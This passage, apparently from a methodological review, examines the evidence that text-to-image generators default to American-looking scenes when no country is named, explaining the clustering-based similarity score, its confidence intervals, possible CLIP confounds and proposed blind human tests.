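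The existing pictures would allow a better test of gender. A researcher could mix the "man" and "woman" pictures in known proportions, calculate each mixture's similarity to both groups, and see which mixture matches the "person" pictures. People who don't know the prompts could label perceived gender and skin tone to check the result. Repeating the comparison on cropped faces would show how much the background and clothes contribute.

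### Pictures with no country named

*Exposing Blindspots* compared images whose prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States with images whose prompts named no country. Five generators produced images of houses, food, weddings, athletes and other subjects in traditional, modern and unspecified versions. The images from prompts that named no country were closest to the American ones, with a score of 0.892.

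This score is not a cosine similarity between pictures. For each generator, the researchers reduced the CLIP embeddings to their two main directions of variation and grouped the pictures into clusters. They then compared the share of each country's pictures in every cluster. With **p** and **q** for two countries' lists of shares, the score *h* combines the cosine similarity *c* of the lists with their Jensen–Shannon divergence *J*, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

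$$h=\frac{2\,c(\mathbf p,\mathbf q)\,[1-J(\mathbf p,\mathbf q)]}{c(\mathbf p,\mathbf q)+[1-J(\mathbf p,\mathbf q)]}$$

A score of 1 means that the shares are identical, but at 0.892 they can still differ a lot. For example, with natural logarithms, two countries score 0.892 if one has 70%, 20% and 10% of its pictures in three clusters and the other has 38%, 40% and 22%.

China and Korea scored almost as high (0.888), as did Kenya and Nigeria (0.864). The 95% confidence intervals for all three pairs overlap widely, so the data don't show that the American pair is closer than the other two. India's pictures were also often closest to those for the United States or those without a country.

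CLIP could have contributed to these scores because its image embeddings may separate some countries poorly, as *No Filter* found for models trained only on English captions. Reducing the embeddings to two directions also discards information, and the strongest directions may separate food from buildings or photographs from paintings instead of one country from another. Since every country had the same list of subjects, those directions would make all the countries look alike. The result was stable across the five generators, but all the scores relied on CLIP embeddings, so this can't rule out an error in CLIP.

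The pictures may also have been similar because they looked modern rather than specifically American. A second CLIP measure compared each picture with the average traditional and average modern picture of its subject. For all five generators, the American pictures and those without a country were closer to the modern average. The other countries showed no such consistent pattern.

The paper's examples support the researchers' interpretation. Its images of brides, chefs and farmers look nearly the same whether the prompt names the United States or no country. But a few examples can't show how common this is across all the subjects.

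A blind test would give better evidence. People from all six countries could say where each picture made without a country name seems to be set, with "can't tell" as an option. If they mostly chose the United States, the evidence for an American default would not depend on CLIP. Running the same clustering on real photographs from known countries would show how much CLIP itself affects the result. If photographs from the United States and Kenya also scored about 0.89, the score would be too insensitive to support a conclusion about generators.
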